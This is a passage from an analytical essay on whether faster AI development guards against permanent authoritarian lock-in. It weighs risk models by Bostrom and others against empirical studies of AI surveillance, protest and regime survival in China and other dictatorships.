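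In Gan's model, spreading the same progress over more months adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A pause stops transition risk only while it lasts. Safety research makes delay worthwhile by lowering the danger of every later model. In one plan, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows the full-speed schedule, reaching each milestone no more than a year late. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet Gan's limits on danger and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Gan chose the one-year limit because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about that long to catch up if the leader stopped.

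Preparation can also improve without delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that a laboratory could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, without delaying any milestone, by moving computing power from serving customers to safety research. In the waiting model, p falls while T stays the same. Laws and institutions that guard against lock-in could improve in the same way if governments put more people and money into them now.

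### From extinction to lock-in

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not apply their model to authoritarian rule. A miserable global dictatorship might count as a permanent loss of welfare as complete as extinction, but a comfortable one would not, and neither would lock-in within a single country. Pethokoukis discussed the model alongside fears of a permanent global tyranny. Its general method of adding up risk over time does apply to lock-in, but several of its assumptions are harder to transfer.

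If better AI gives rulers better tools of control, the hazard h rises as the world approaches AGI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and extinction, includes a scenario in which faster growth raises the yearly hazard because nobody uses AI to reduce the danger. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models loss of control, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of a full-speed approach to the most capable AI.

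Speed can still reduce the total risk when the hazard is rising, as in the three-level example, where the world gained by hurrying past the worst level. But a rising hazard makes the timing of a delay matter. In the earlier case, where preparation cuts the transition risk from 10 to 6 percent, the improvement justifies waiting about 43 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, but only about two years at 2 percent. If people could prepare equally well at any time, they should delay early, while the hazard is low. If most useful preparation is possible only when AI is nearly ready, a short delay near the end could be better even at the higher hazard.

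It is less clear that a safe level beyond AGI exists for lock-in than for disease or war. AI could help citizens protect free institutions so well that no dictator could overturn them. It could also leave every later generation exposed to a new seizure of power. In the second case, lock-in would eventually happen, and a temporary speedup would make it happen sooner without making it less likely.

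**The planner may want lock-in.** Extinction would kill the planner along with everyone else, so a richer planner spends more to prevent it. A ruler who expects to be in charge after a lock-in has no such reason to prevent it, and might spend the extra wealth on cameras and police. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of speed, and with lock-in, the people who set policy may be the source of the danger.

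**Safeguards may not speed up with technology.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a case where protections improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. The hazard at time t is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazards add up to 2 over all time, and civilization has about a 13.5 percent chance of surviving. If technology grows faster, like 1 + t to the power 1.5, the hazards add up without limit and survival is impossible, even though the safeguards are the same.

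Courts and legislatures may be closer to this case than to the one with the ideal planner, if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that these institutions will keep working at their usual speed. In the earlier example, a democracy's safeguards will be ready in 2034, and it can build AGI in 2032 or, with a crash program, in 2030. If the hazard is 0.2 percent a year before AGI and 3 percent a year from AGI until the safeguards are ready, the total risk between 2030 and 2034 is 6.2 percent without the crash program and 11.3 percent with it.

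The model has a single level of technology for the whole world, so faster progress moves all technologies forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research. The equivalent for lock-in would be to develop secure communications faster than surveillance tools. The model also leaves out one country's lead over another, which is what many advocates of speed care about most.

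### Bostrom's case for haste and a brief pause

Bostrom also weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of launching superintelligence, but in his models the state risk is ordinary death. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, which means a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut mortality to the level of healthy 20-year-olds, raising average remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would increase life expectancy even if it had almost a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

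Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety research makes the launch less dangerous. If the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait under Bostrom's basic formula is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 percent and about nine years for an initial risk of 50 percent. The best wait is longest when safety work makes steady but fairly slow progress, since very fast progress finishes the work soon and very slow progress means waiting gains little.

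These recommendations depend heavily on the 2.5 percent yearly hazard. Suppose a planner cared only about lock-in and put the yearly hazard at 0.2 percent, with the same 20 percent initial risk falling at the same rate. The safest delay under the waiting rule would be about 22 years instead of eight months. This planner would ignore the deaths in the meantime, which Bostrom set out to count. But the example shows that his arithmetic does not make speed the best protection against dictatorship.

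His case for pausing late is that safety work speeds up once researchers have the real system to study. He expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then perhaps another year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts from a few months to a few years. If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, he finds that the best launch date depends on the results. Developers should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which requires decision-makers who will act on a bad result.

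Bostrom also discusses political risk outside his equations. He thinks AI just short of AGI might destabilize political processes or trigger a major war, which would favor a shorter wait, but he models this only as a higher death rate. He also lists political side effects of a pause. For example, a national security exemption could move AI into the military and make a coup easier, and enforcing a pause has its own dangers. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions, since that needs no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up.

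He also sets aside the interests of people who do not yet exist, leaving them to later work. This is a serious omission for anyone applying his results to lock-in, because most of the people who would live under a thousand-year dictatorship have not been born. He adds that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, rejects that disclaimer in *Full speed ahead!* and argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the calculation for existing people first. He objects that the calculation counts people's well-being but not most of their preferences, such as a wish for humanity to continue after them. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone's death in return for living to 1,000.

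His other complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. That would be difficult to get, since no authoritarian regime lets its citizens vote freely even on who governs them.

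## What AI surveillance does to protest: evidence from China

The argument for speed starts from the claim that surveillance is already making authoritarian rule harder to overturn. China is the best place to test this claim for protest. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts about 700 million surveillance cameras in the country, one for every two people. Local police forces buy their own systems at different times, so researchers can compare places that have a technology with places that don't yet.

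Some of these tools directly target protest, such as the one described in Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*. Weber writes that the latest language models can help police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, covers AI in policing, courts, prisons and online censorship. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patented algorithm that would rate people as high risk if, for example, they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month or had not left home for a week. Patents and sales pitches show what police might want, but it is unclear whether police will ever fully deploy such systems, and only data on unrest can show whether the technology works.

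### How "AI-tocracy" separates cause from effect

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence. It examines facial recognition using three sets of records. The first covers 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news articles around the world. Only about a quarter of these episodes were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for material aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

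The second dataset was a government database of 2,997,105 procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. The economists matched it with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts between these companies and the police or other public security bodies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The third dataset recorded the new software that the companies registered with the government.

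A simple comparison of places with and without AI would be misleading. If police buy AI where people protest, cities with a lot of AI will also have a lot of unrest, and the technology will look useless or even harmful to the regime. Economic growth could also increase both AI purchases and unrest.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather on a given day, but it has no obvious link to a police department's plans for buying software. They took 18 weather measures and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Because weather can stop a protest only if people were planning one, they gave it extra weight on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. As a check, they tested whether weather predicted AI purchases without this adjustment. It did not, as one would expect if weather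 affects purchases only through unrest.

### Unrest and police purchases

When unrest in a prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, was one standard deviation higher, its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies. The increase was roughly 0.7 of a contract for every 18 extra episodes of unrest.

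With the weather method, the estimate rises to between 0.35 and 0.38. But this method splits the data at random, and the result varies somewhat with the split. The median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, so the true effect may be closer to the simple comparison than to the higher figures.

Most of the extra purchases came in the quarter just after the unrest and few before it, which suggests police were reacting to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols.

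### AI and later unrest

To test whether police AI suppressed unrest, Beraja and colleagues compared how much weather favorable to protest raised unrest in prefectures with different stocks of the technology. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one standard deviation improvement in the weather for protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. A stock one standard deviation larger cut that effect by a quarter, to 0.69.

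A larger stock of AI and cameras together cut it by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, perhaps because footage of a crowd is of limited use until a person or program can identify the people in it. AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect either. This makes it less likely that calm cities were simply well-run cities that tended to adopt new technology.

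The one-quarter reduction was in the effect of weather on unrest, not in unrest itself. In average weather, a larger stock of AI made almost no difference to unrest, and prefectures with larger stocks of both AI and cameras even had more of it, possibly because earlier unrest had led their police to buy the equipment. The technology seems to have reduced unrest mainly when the weather was good for protest.

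The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The baseline estimate is statistically significant at the 10 percent level and just misses the 5 percent level, but it is significant at that level too when the economists control for population.

Another weakness is that the unrest data come from news reports. If police with better surveillance also got better at keeping protests out of the news, reported protests would fall even if actual protests did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally leave local unrest alone, and that their counts closely match Radio Free Asia's. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. These checks make the problem less worrying but do not rule it out.

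Although the weather is random, police purchases of AI are not, so a crackdown that was harsher in the places that bought the most AI could distort the results. A crackdown that hit every prefecture equally would not, because the method removes changes common to the whole country. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes growing suppression of civil rights between 2012 and 2020, almost the same years as the unrest data. Beraja and colleagues got nearly the same result after controlling for police hiring, but hiring figures would not capture measures such as arresting a lawyer or closing a charity.

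The study's main estimates also leave out contracts signed by provincial governments, which issued almost 40 percent of the public security AI contracts in Xinjiang. The study is therefore least informative about the region where surveillance is most severe. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that surveillance of Uyghurs there also includes AI risk scores. Average effects in other prefectures may be a poor guide to what such a system can do.

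### Repression as a customer for AI

Beraja and colleagues also studied companies whose first government contract came from a public security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years of winning the contract, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

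The likely reason is that police work brings in money and a large amount of data, both of which a company can reuse for other products. A system trained to find a face in a crowd can also recognize shoppers. The economists found no sign that the contracts hurt companies that didn't get them, but they could not check whether the boom in facial recognition drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI. Most of the new products were also small advances.

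The two halves of the study form a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help companies improve it, and better AI helps police control unrest. The economists call a regime that sustains this loop an "AI-tocracy".

Because of this loop, Chinese police would have reason to keep paying for better surveillance even if American laboratories slowed down. This supports people who doubt that free countries can protect anyone by slowing down on their own. It is weaker evidence about the race to AGI, because improving facial recognition is a much narrower task than building AGI. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability comes mainly from AI, or that its AI industry owes its success mainly to repression.

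### More arrests and less welfare

Fewer protests could mean that people are less angry, or that police are catching organizers earlier. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) offers evidence for the second explanation. The paper starts from the premise that dictators do not know who their real opponents are, since people hide their views when honesty is dangerous. Without this knowledge, a ruler has to provide clinics, pensions and other benefits for everyone to keep the moderate majority from joining the radicals. A ruler who can identify the radicals can arrest them instead, which is cheaper. Digital surveillance should therefore lead to more targeted arrests and less spending on public benefits.

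Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that different parts of China completed at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and train stations. If a known petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups and estimated that the system raised county spending on public security in the early group by 3.6 to 11.6 percent. The two figures come from different statistical methods, and Xu treats them as lower and upper bounds.

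In the same counties, welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. Agricultural spending also grew less. The total shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so Xu doubts that local governments were simply moving money from one budget to another.

To estimate the effect on arrests, Xu used the project's second phase, in which 660 pilot counties and districts received networks of street cameras in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. A database kept by a US congressional commission had 4,531 usable records of political detentions from 2006 to 2017. The cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners per county each year, almost doubling the average of 0.13. That is about 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, although the records surely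 miss many cases. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

By 2017, the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, which would mean the surveillance had worked, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, which would mean it was losing its effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

Most of the technology Xu studied was not advanced AI. The first phase was mostly databases and identity checks, and police added facial recognition to the cameras only later. Much of the regime's gain therefore came from tools that already existed in 2005, and slowing the most advanced AI research would not take them away.

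### Software, cameras and people

*AI-tocracy* suggested that facial recognition reduces unrest but cameras alone do not. A newer study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, found a similar pattern with nearly fifteen times as many events. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to how many protests a city had.

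The street-level data help to explain why. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 meters, but some of it seems to have moved to places 200 to 400 meters away. People seem to have avoided the cameras but kept protesting. With facial recognition, police can follow a person from one street to the next and reach an organizer before a crowd forms. These are correlations, however, and a city that buys a lot of facial recognition may also be stricter in other ways.

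The effect of cameras is still in dispute. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) found that both cameras and human watchers reduced protest, but that only the watchers made complaints less likely to grow into unrest. Local governments hire large numbers of watchers to patrol neighborhoods, visit residents whom the state considers a threat and settle disputes. Guo found that many neighborhoods score watchers out of ten each month. Watchers lose one point for missing a visit to a person on the watch list and two to five for failing to stop a complaint from turning into collective action.

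Such workers can cheat, for example by reporting patrols they never made. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), a summary from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, describes the sociologist Han Zhang's research on this problem. Zhang's team used 51,611 procurement contracts to study cities that track their neighborhood workers with GPS and make them upload live photos from patrols. These cities had significantly fewer protests. The state benefited from using the technology to monitor its own staff as well as the public.

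This result is only partly relevant to whether AI can remove what has ended authoritarian regimes in the past. GPS tracking makes it harder for a neighborhood worker to skip a patrol, but it would not make a soldier willing to fire on a crowd, which is a much rarer and more serious test of loyalty.

Human labor may still matter more than software. Weber cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers and spies have done more than cameras or AI to help the Communist Party suppress dissent. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) likewise attributes the system's strength to party organization combined with technology, and suggests that other governments are unlikely to match it just by buying the equipment. Weber thinks the party is trying to use drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots to reduce its dependence on people. But in 2025 police robots could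 only identify suspicious behavior, and officers still had to make the arrests.

Public reactions to surveillance could weaken its effect over time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. They found that surveillance made people more likely to follow everyday rules, but the effect faded as people got used to being watched and reconsidered the risks. Xu (2022) found in experiments and survey data that digital surveillance discourages political participation, and argued that it can spread quickly because people find it unintrusive and rarely resist it. Both findings could be true if people accept surveillance and gradually stop worrying about it.

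### Fewer protests and the regime's survival

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI "entrenches the regime", but they measured unrest rather than the regime's chance of survival. Studies within China cannot measure that chance directly, because all prefectures have the same national government, which has not fallen. Testing whether AI helps regimes survive requires comparisons between countries.

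Much local unrest does not threaten the regime. Workers who demand unpaid wages may want Beijing to step in against a corrupt local official. Beraja and colleagues cite research suggesting that reports of local protest can help the central government learn what its officials are doing. If surveillance stops such protests, the party may face less unrest but also know less about local problems.

Even under assumptions that favor the case for lock-in, the effect of AI on protest may fall well short of it. If only protest can bring down a dictatorship, the dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, and AI halves that chance, then its chance of lasting a century rises from about 13 to 37 percent. That is substantial entrenchment, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is only about one in 23,000. An effect this large would be far from lock-in unless it kept growing as the technology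 improved.

A lack of protest can also hide a great deal of anger. People may pretend to support a government they privately dislike, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification." The Diplomat (2021) argues that neither rulers nor dissidents can know how many people must join a protest before everyone else does, and that China's leaders are no better at judging this than those of Poland, East Germany and Romania were in 1989. A regime could therefore have few protests for years and still be close to a revolt.

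*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that better AI will not solve this problem. Suppose police use a system that is 99 percent accurate to scan a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Police can ignore most of these alerts and miss real opponents, or act on them and make thousands of new enemies. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

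The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. A system that was 99.99 percent accurate would flag only about 100 innocent people, and police could check those by hand. Xu's results also suggest that even older surveillance helped police find more of the people they were looking for. A dictatorship needs only enough accuracy to stop organizers from building a movement. The stronger part of the argument is that people change their behavior once they know what the system looks for, and that local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

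In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the COVID health codes of bank depositors red, which kept some of them from traveling to a protest over their frozen savings. It also showed the public that a health measure could be used as a political weapon. That November, thousands of people in several cities protested against lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Weber describes these as probably the largest antigovernment protests since those of 1989, which the Communist Party crushed by force.

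The government dropped most of its COVID restrictions within weeks, on December 7, amid economic strain as well as protest. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometers at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, mostly for fun. According to Weber, the authorities had watched the rides with cameras and drones for weeks, but the size of the crowds still shocked them.

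## Whether digital repression makes dictatorships last longer

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared about 80 dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 to see whether digital repression protected them from protest and collapse. Those that used more of it were less likely to collapse than those that used less. But when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, its chance of collapse hardly changed.

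If surveillance is making authoritarian rule harder to overturn, a regime should become more secure after it acquires the tools. A difference in durability between heavy and light users is not enough to support the first premise of the argument for speed.

### Measuring digital repression

The study relies on the Digital Society Project, which asks experts on each country to rate how its government behaves online. Frantz and colleagues combined six of these ratings into an index: how much the government censors social media, how closely it monitors political posts, how often it blocks websites, how often it shuts down social media, how often it shuts down the whole internet, and how widely people use state-controlled platforms. One unit on the index is slightly more than a standard deviation among dictatorships. Dictatorships averaged 0.79 and democracies −0.51, and North Korea had the highest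 score.

Dictatorships scored only slightly higher than democracies on a separate index of what governments were technically able to do online, averaging 0.39 against −0.11. Eritrea and Tajikistan used far more digital repression than their technical capacity would suggest, since a government needs little skill to switch off the internet.

The index therefore captures censorship and shutdowns much better than AI. None of the six ratings covers cameras, facial recognition or police databases, the tools examined in the Chinese studies. The index also agrees poorly with two independent counts of internet shutdowns, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Frantz and colleagues think this is partly because the counts include many local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while the experts rate what happens nationally. The two counts barely agree with each other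 either.

### Protest and the fall of dictatorships

Protest has become a more common way for dictatorships to end. Of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests ended 16 percent. Of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ended only about 9 percent and protests ended 23 percent, the same share as elections. Some of those elections were a response to mass protest.

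In an average year, 58 percent of the dictatorships in the study faced at least one antigovernment protest. When a regime raised its digital repression by one unit, its chance of facing a protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, and the amount of protest fell by roughly 6 to 10 percent. The study compares protests with the previous year's repression because experts' ratings for a year reflect everything that happened in it. For example, Tunisia's repression ratings dropped sharply after Tunisians overthrew Ben Ali in 2011. In a same-year comparison, that drop could have looked like a cause of the uprising rather than a result.

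In Cambodia, thousands protested after a fraudulent election in July 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for antigovernment activity online. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one in 2017. But the government also used force, so it is unclear from this case how much the digital measures contributed to the decline.

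### The effect on survival

Between 2001 and 2017, 41 dictatorships collapsed for reasons other than a foreign invasion. A dictatorship had about a 3.7 percent chance of collapse in any given year. If a regime scored one unit higher on digital repression than another, its chance was about 1.3 percentage points lower, or roughly a third less. This estimate adjusts for differences in technical capacity, online activity, income per person, military leadership and whether the regime had a supporting political party. The gap was about 1 point early in the period and closer to 2 points at the end.

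The result is much weaker when each regime is compared only with itself over time. A one-unit increase went with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the chance of collapse, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Even the larger figure is shaky. Frantz and colleagues mark it as statistically significant in one place and call it insignificant in another. They found no significant effect with other standard methods, one of which reversed the sign of the estimate. Because some cases lacked data, their models include only 35 collapses, and they conclude that there are "too few regime collapse events" to find consistent patterns.

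I calculate from Frantz and colleagues' figures that one of their insignificant estimates would need about 3.4 times as much data to become significant, or nearly 60 years instead of 17, if the pattern held. They suggest that twice as much would be enough, but doubling a sample shrinks the margin of error by only about 30 percent, not by half as they assume.

### Why the two comparisons differ

Dictatorships that repress heavily online differ from the others in ways that also help them survive. North Korea, China, Saudi Arabia and Oman are among the highest scorers on digital repression. The study dates China's regime to 1949 and Oman's to 1741, so both were durable long before anyone could censor social media. Party organization or oil money could explain both why such regimes last and why they are able to censor so extensively. In the study's estimates, having a supporting party was associated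 with a chance of collapse about 3.5 points lower, a much bigger difference than for one unit of digital repression.

Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, gives another reason to doubt that digital technology is the main reason some dictatorships last longer. He examined 83 nondemocratic regimes to find which combinations of conditions lead to heavy use of censorship, surveillance and disinformation. Widespread internet and social media use was not enough on its own, and a history of violent repression mattered much more. A regime with an experienced secret police is likely to adopt digital tools quickly, and it may already have been hard to overthrow.

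Comparing a regime with its own past removes these lasting differences, but only about 18.5 percent of the variation in the index comes from changes within regimes. North Korea was at the top throughout, so its record provides almost no evidence about what happens when digital repression rises. When real changes are small, errors in the experts' ratings also make up a larger share of the measured change, which tends to push the estimated effect toward zero.

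Timing may also hide an effect. "AI-tocracy" found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest, and other governments probably step up censorship when they are threatened. If so, digital repression would rise along with the risk of collapse, and it would look less effective than it was. Comparing each year's collapses with the previous year's repression solves only part of this problem, because a crisis can last for years.

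The protest results allow a rough check on these estimates. A one-unit increase in digital repression lowered the chance of protest by about 5 percentage points from a base of 58, or 9 percent. Protests and elections together ended about 46 percent of the dictatorships that fell. If both kinds of collapse became 9 percent rarer, the yearly chance of collapse would fall by about 0.15 points, from 3.7 to 3.55 percent. This is closer to the 0.4-point effect found within regimes than to the 1.3-point effect found between them. The true effect could be larger if digital repression mainly stops the biggest protests, or if it also protects rulers from their own allies.

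### How far this is from lock-in

If digital repression caused the entire 1.3-point gap, and a regime's chance of collapse stays the same every year, the technology would lengthen the average life of a dictatorship by about 15 years, from 27 to 42.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (average in the study) | 27 years | 2% | practically zero |
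| 2.4% (one unit more digital repression) | 42 years | 9% | 1 in 35 billion |
| 2.0% (no collapses through protest or elections) | 50 years | 13% | 1 in 600 million |
| 1.7% (the effect near the end of the period) | 59 years | 18% | 1 in 28 million |
| 0.07% | about 1,400 years | 93% | 50% |

An increase from 2 to 9 percent in the chance of lasting a century entrenches a regime substantially, and 15 more years of dictatorship could take up much of a person's working life. But for a regime to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk of ending would have to be 0.07 percent, some fifty times lower than the average. If each additional unit of digital repression cut the risk by the same proportion, about a third, the regime would need roughly nine more units to reach that level. Each dictatorship's average score in the study lies between about −1 and 3.

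The row for 2.0 percent shows the case in which digital repression prevents every collapse through protest or elections but no others. The average dictatorship would still last only 50 years, because coups, civil wars and other events would continue to end regimes. To come close to lock-in, a technology would also have to protect the regime from its own insiders.

Lock-in also depends on what replaces a fallen regime. Of the 35 collapses in the models, 26 led to democracy, a much larger share than in the data for 1946 to 2010, but some of these democracies were short-lived. Egypt's dictatorship fell in 2011, and the study records a new one from 2013. Frantz and colleagues also tested whether digital repression was linked to transitions to democracy alone, the closest measure of reversal. Regimes that used more digital repression generally had fewer of these transitions, but the difference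 was not statistically significant.

This arithmetic assumes that the yearly chance of collapse stays constant, which may be its weakest part. If regimes get better at using the tools each year, their chance of collapse could keep falling, and the growth of the gap from 1 to 2 points may be a sign of this. Seventeen years of data with 35 collapses are not enough to tell whether that trend is real or will continue.

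### Violence alongside surveillance

Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, political killings and torture also increased, even though a government that can watch its opponents might have less need for violence. Changes in digital repression predicted later changes in violence, but not the other way around. In Egypt, the government installed spyware on dissidents' phones, and police had reportedly arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result by 2019.

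Research on the Syrian civil war helps explain the connection. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) compared internet access in different parts of the country with new data on killings, separating targeted killings from indiscriminate ones. The government tended to kill specific targets where it kept the internet running and could monitor messages, while more of its killing was indiscriminate where it slowed or cut access.

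A shutdown therefore makes it harder for opponents to organize, but it also deprives the security services of information about them. In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief summarizing her book, Gohdes adds that online surveillance mattered less where the Syrian government already had people on the ground gathering intelligence. She also describes Iran's nationwide shutdown of November 2019, which took most Iranians offline and helped hide the security forces' violent suppression of mass protests.

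The political scientists Dragu and Lupu, in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, expect violence to fall over the long run. In their game-theoretic model, governments and opponents each anticipate what the other will do with new technology. Governments respond by investing more in preventing opposition groups from forming, and a government that succeeds has fewer mass protests to put down by force. Dragu and Lupu suggest this may explain why China has not had another massacre on the scale of Tiananmen Square.

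Both accounts could be right over different periods. Better surveillance may lead to more arrests and torture at first, and to less violence once the opposition is too weak to organize. Frantz and colleagues also doubted that the increase would last, although their long-run estimates were positive too. The size of their estimated effect varies widely with the measure of violence used, although it is always positive. Year-to-year changes in two leading measures have a correlation of only 0.05.

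Being able to arrest ten organizers at home matters for a regime's survival because its ruler then does not have to order soldiers to fire on ten thousand people and risk the soldiers refusing.

### Evidence since 2020

The ratings used in the 2020 study now cover several more years. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) combines eight of them for 2004 to 2024. Like the 2020 study, it includes censorship, monitoring, blocking and shutdowns, but it drops state-controlled platforms and adds arrests for political posts and the spread of false information at home by governments and parties. Feldstein designed the index to show which countries use digital repression and how, so it does not test whether repression makes regimes last longer.

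Repeating the survival test with the new data would probably still give an inconclusive result. About two dictatorships collapsed each year in the 2020 study's models. At that rate, seven more years would add about 14 collapses to the original 35, far short of the roughly 120 that the estimate above would need.

A country can still score high on the index without advanced technology. Slides presented to the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, list North Korea, Turkmenistan, Eritrea, South Sudan, Iran and China as the most digitally repressive countries of 2022. Eritrea and South Sudan are among the poorest countries in the world, and few of their people are online.

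Dictatorships that extensively censor, monitor and shut down the internet can still fall. Domestic opponents have overthrown at least four of the twenty dictatorships with the highest average digital repression scores in Frantz and colleagues' study: Tunisia's in 2011, Sudan's in 2019, and Bangladesh's and Syria's in 2024. Four is fewer than the average collapse rate would predict for twenty regimes over more than two decades, which fits the finding that regimes that use more digital repression last longer.

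Governments' use of these tools is still growing. Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners recorded 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Vesteinsson and Baker 2025) reports a 15th consecutive year of decline in global internet freedom. Bangladesh improved the most, after its uprising.

Disinformation may help rulers in a way that doesn't show up in protest data. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that autocrats were more likely to stay in power where their governments spread more false information online. They argue that spreading false information helps a ruler justify purges and discourages rivals within the elite from organizing. Their result is about whether individual leaders stay in power, not whether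 regimes survive.

All these comparisons start with countries that are already authoritarian, but the researchers at PRIO think AI may matter more in countries that are still becoming so. China added AI to a network of human watchers that took decades to build, whereas a government without such a network can now quickly gain some of the same abilities by buying a package of cameras and software. According to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), a study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance. Such purchases could increase the number of dictatorships, without making any existing one last longer, if they help elected leaders abolish fair elections.

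### What older data can tell us about AI

The 2020 study's data end before generative AI, which can write text and analyze conversations at scale, came into wide use. The study can therefore test only the claim that older digital tools were already making dictatorships nearly permanent, and its results don't support that claim. The argument that free societies face a deadline has to rely on what newer tools will add.

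Language models might give a small or poor dictatorship something like the reach of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Frantz and colleagues point out that the Stasi had about one spy for every 66 citizens, and most dictatorships cannot recruit on that scale. Language models can read far more messages than any such force could. The political scientists Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Authoritarianism Transforms* that digital technology is changing the nature of dictatorship itself. If they are right, the rate at which earlier dictatorships collapsed may be a poor guide to the future.

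Past evidence does not show that newer tools will always work better, though. In the 2020 study, digital repression's effect on whether any protest took place was strongest in the 2000s and had weakened by 2017, while its effect on the number of protests had grown. Citizens also adapt, and Chen and Zhan found that even reinforced surveillance could not sustain the early rise in compliance.

Data from the generative AI period will not soon show whether AI helps dictatorships last longer. If dictatorships keep collapsing at about two a year, only about eight will have fallen in the four years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Even if AI had halved the chance of collapse, researchers would struggle to distinguish the effect from chance. Governments will have to decide how fast to develop AI long before collapse rates can show its effect on dictatorships.

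## How authoritarian rule has been reversed

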